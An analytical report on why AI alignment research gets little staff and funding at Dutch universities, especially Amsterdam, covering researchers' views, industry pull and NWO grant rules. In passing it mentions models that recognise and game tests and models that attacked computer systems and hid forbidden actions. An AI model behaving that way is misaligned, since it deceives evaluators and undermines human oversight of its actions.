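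Lize Alberts is the closest thing to an alignment specialist on the Vrije Universiteit's academic staff. According to the university, Alberts studied the alignment of social AI agents at Google during a doctorate and now works on systems that respect people's autonomy and long-term goals. Alberts is affiliated with the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, so the older Dutch programmes attract some people with a background in alignment.

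Eindhoven University of Technology has made the largest institutional commitment to "safe AI". It sought several founding members for a Center for Safe AI in an undated notice, *Assistant Professors in Safe AI*. One of the centre's five themes is value alignment, which the university explains in terms of fairness, accountability, justice and transparency. The others include compliance with the law, robustness and efficient use of resources. A researcher could study the control of very capable systems there, but the university doesn't ask for such work in the notice.

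### What researchers have said

Roel Dobbe of Delft argues forcefully for putting present harms first. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion article that quotes Dobbe, says talk of existential risk draws attention away from documented harms and human rights violations. It calls superintelligence scenarios science fiction and says techniques such as RLHF have little to do with real safety engineering.

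Dobbe's engineering argument is better than the remark about science fiction. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, because software can work exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident. They also know that software becomes dangerous when it is so complex that nobody can say what it should and should not do. Dobbe therefore calls frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, "unsafe-by-design". Bakker's primer makes nearly the same observation but concludes that researchers must learn to align such models, while Dobbe doubts that work on the model alone can make them safe.

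The article also compares AI testing to a 2008 food scandal, in which an American company retested contaminated peanuts until it got a negative result. The comparison gives a good reason to distrust tests that a company runs on its own products. It also gives a reason for alignment research, since a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass even an honest test. The article's claim that the dangers have nothing to do with capability is less convincing, because a system that can find and exploit weaknesses in other computers creates hazards that a less capable one does not.

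Most of the people who see alignment as an urgent problem of its own have been doctoral students. Bereska (2023) gave "existential risk, threatening the future of humanity" as a reason for researchers at an ELLIS meeting to care about alignment. Around the same time, Lang, whose thesis has a similar aim, published an essay urging the field to prepare for more academics to join, but few in Amsterdam have done so.

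A third view is that interpretability and causality serve both purposes. Bereska and Gavves argued for interpretability on safety grounds in their review, and Gavves is the most senior Amsterdam machine learning researcher to have done so in print. Magliacane likewise lists safety alongside robustness and generalisation. This view lets funders pay for interpretability without accepting any claim about catastrophe. But it gives them no reason to fund questions that matter mainly to alignment, such as what a system learns from RLHF when reviewers see only part of what it does.

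The university's best-known AI researchers have been less explicit about alignment. AMLab lists Max Welling's topics as geometric deep learning, generative models and molecular simulation. According to his profile at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, Maarten de Rijke aims to build technology "to connect people to information". The publicly stated reasons for Zuidema's InDeep project concern reliability and bias. None of this amounts to a position on alignment, since a researcher can think the problem serious and still prefer to work on molecules or search engines.

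### Which explanations hold up

Amsterdam is a poor place to look for evidence that research on future risks takes money from research on present harms, because alignment has received so little funding there. Warnings about future risks do not seem to distract the public from present harms. According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that people who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed alert to its present dangers. Their study did not test how funders divide a budget, so research on future risks could still take money from research on present harms in other countries or where larger sums are involved.

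Academic rewards no longer explain much either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The share on AI safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The classification was based only on titles and abstracts, and it counted safety work beyond alignment, but a few doubtful cases could not account for a rise this large. Lang's paper on partial observation appeared at one of these conferences in 2024.

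A professor choosing a speciality in 2019 would have seen a much smaller field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, an American project that tracks research, found that safety was still a very small part of AI research in 2023, despite a jump that year. The field has also grown outside America. ETO's *AI safety* counts 2,588 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a German organisation, 5% of the world total. Careers and research groups change more slowly than conference programmes, so some of Amsterdam's present profile probably reflects choices that made sense when the field was smaller.

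Doubts about catastrophic risk may have influenced those choices, and some Dutch academics have such doubts. Radboud Recharge's *Artificial intelligence*, published by Radboud University in Nijmegen, argues that present problems come first and that progress towards general AI is "not moving that fast". The second claim looks wrong now that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, although that behaviour is far from evidence that they would disempower humanity.

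The question is also more open in the Netherlands than these sceptics suggest. The country has a representative on the panel that advised Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues including the Utrecht philosopher Carina Prunkl, assesses the sceptics' reasoning. It is unknown whether doubt explains what Amsterdam's senior researchers have chosen to study, because the best-known of them have not given it as a reason.

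Competition from industry has probably had more effect. Welling works mostly for CuspAI, and de Rijke is also a vice-president at Ahold Delhaize, so companies with little interest in alignment take up much of their time. Younger researchers who do care about alignment have found more opportunities elsewhere. Bakker went to Qualcomm, Hanna spent six months at Anthropic, and Lang looked for research positions in AI safety through a personal website. The closest the ILLC came to offering such a position was the NWO-funded postdoc in Titov's group, and the University of Amsterdam's *Postdoctoral researcher in large language models* includes safety in only one of its four topics. But industry competes for researchers in every part of AI, and AMLab still offered a post in AI for science.

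The ICAI labs avoid alignment because every topic there needs a partner who wants it, but funding rules don't explain why alignment is absent from NWO's open competition. VU Amsterdam says the grants in the programme that funded Baraka are for "innovative, high-quality, fundamental research". The ILLC has won such grants for simplicial type theory and cyclic proofs, neither of which has an obvious commercial use. Baraka's success also suggests that using the word "alignment" doesn't hurt a proposal.

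A government that mainly wants people to use AI could also fund alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that when Britain launched the Alignment Project, it said that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". ROBUST has much the same purpose.

NWO may have received few alignment proposals. Of the 39 proposals that ILLC lists as in preparation, 26 are for NWO, and the only one of the 39 with alignment in its title is Pezzelle's, which went to London rather than to NWO. Several have no title yet, and some researchers may not apply because they expect to lose. But a large NWO project normally needs a member of staff to lead it, and hardly any at the university specialise in alignment. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by paying doctoral students directly, and Hanna is listed as the principal investigator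 on the OpenAI fellowship. Their money produced research quickly, but it did not create a permanent post, so much of the expertise leaves when the students do. One permanent appointment at the ILLC could change this more than another fellowship, because the specialist could apply to NWO, supervise the next students and stay after they graduate.
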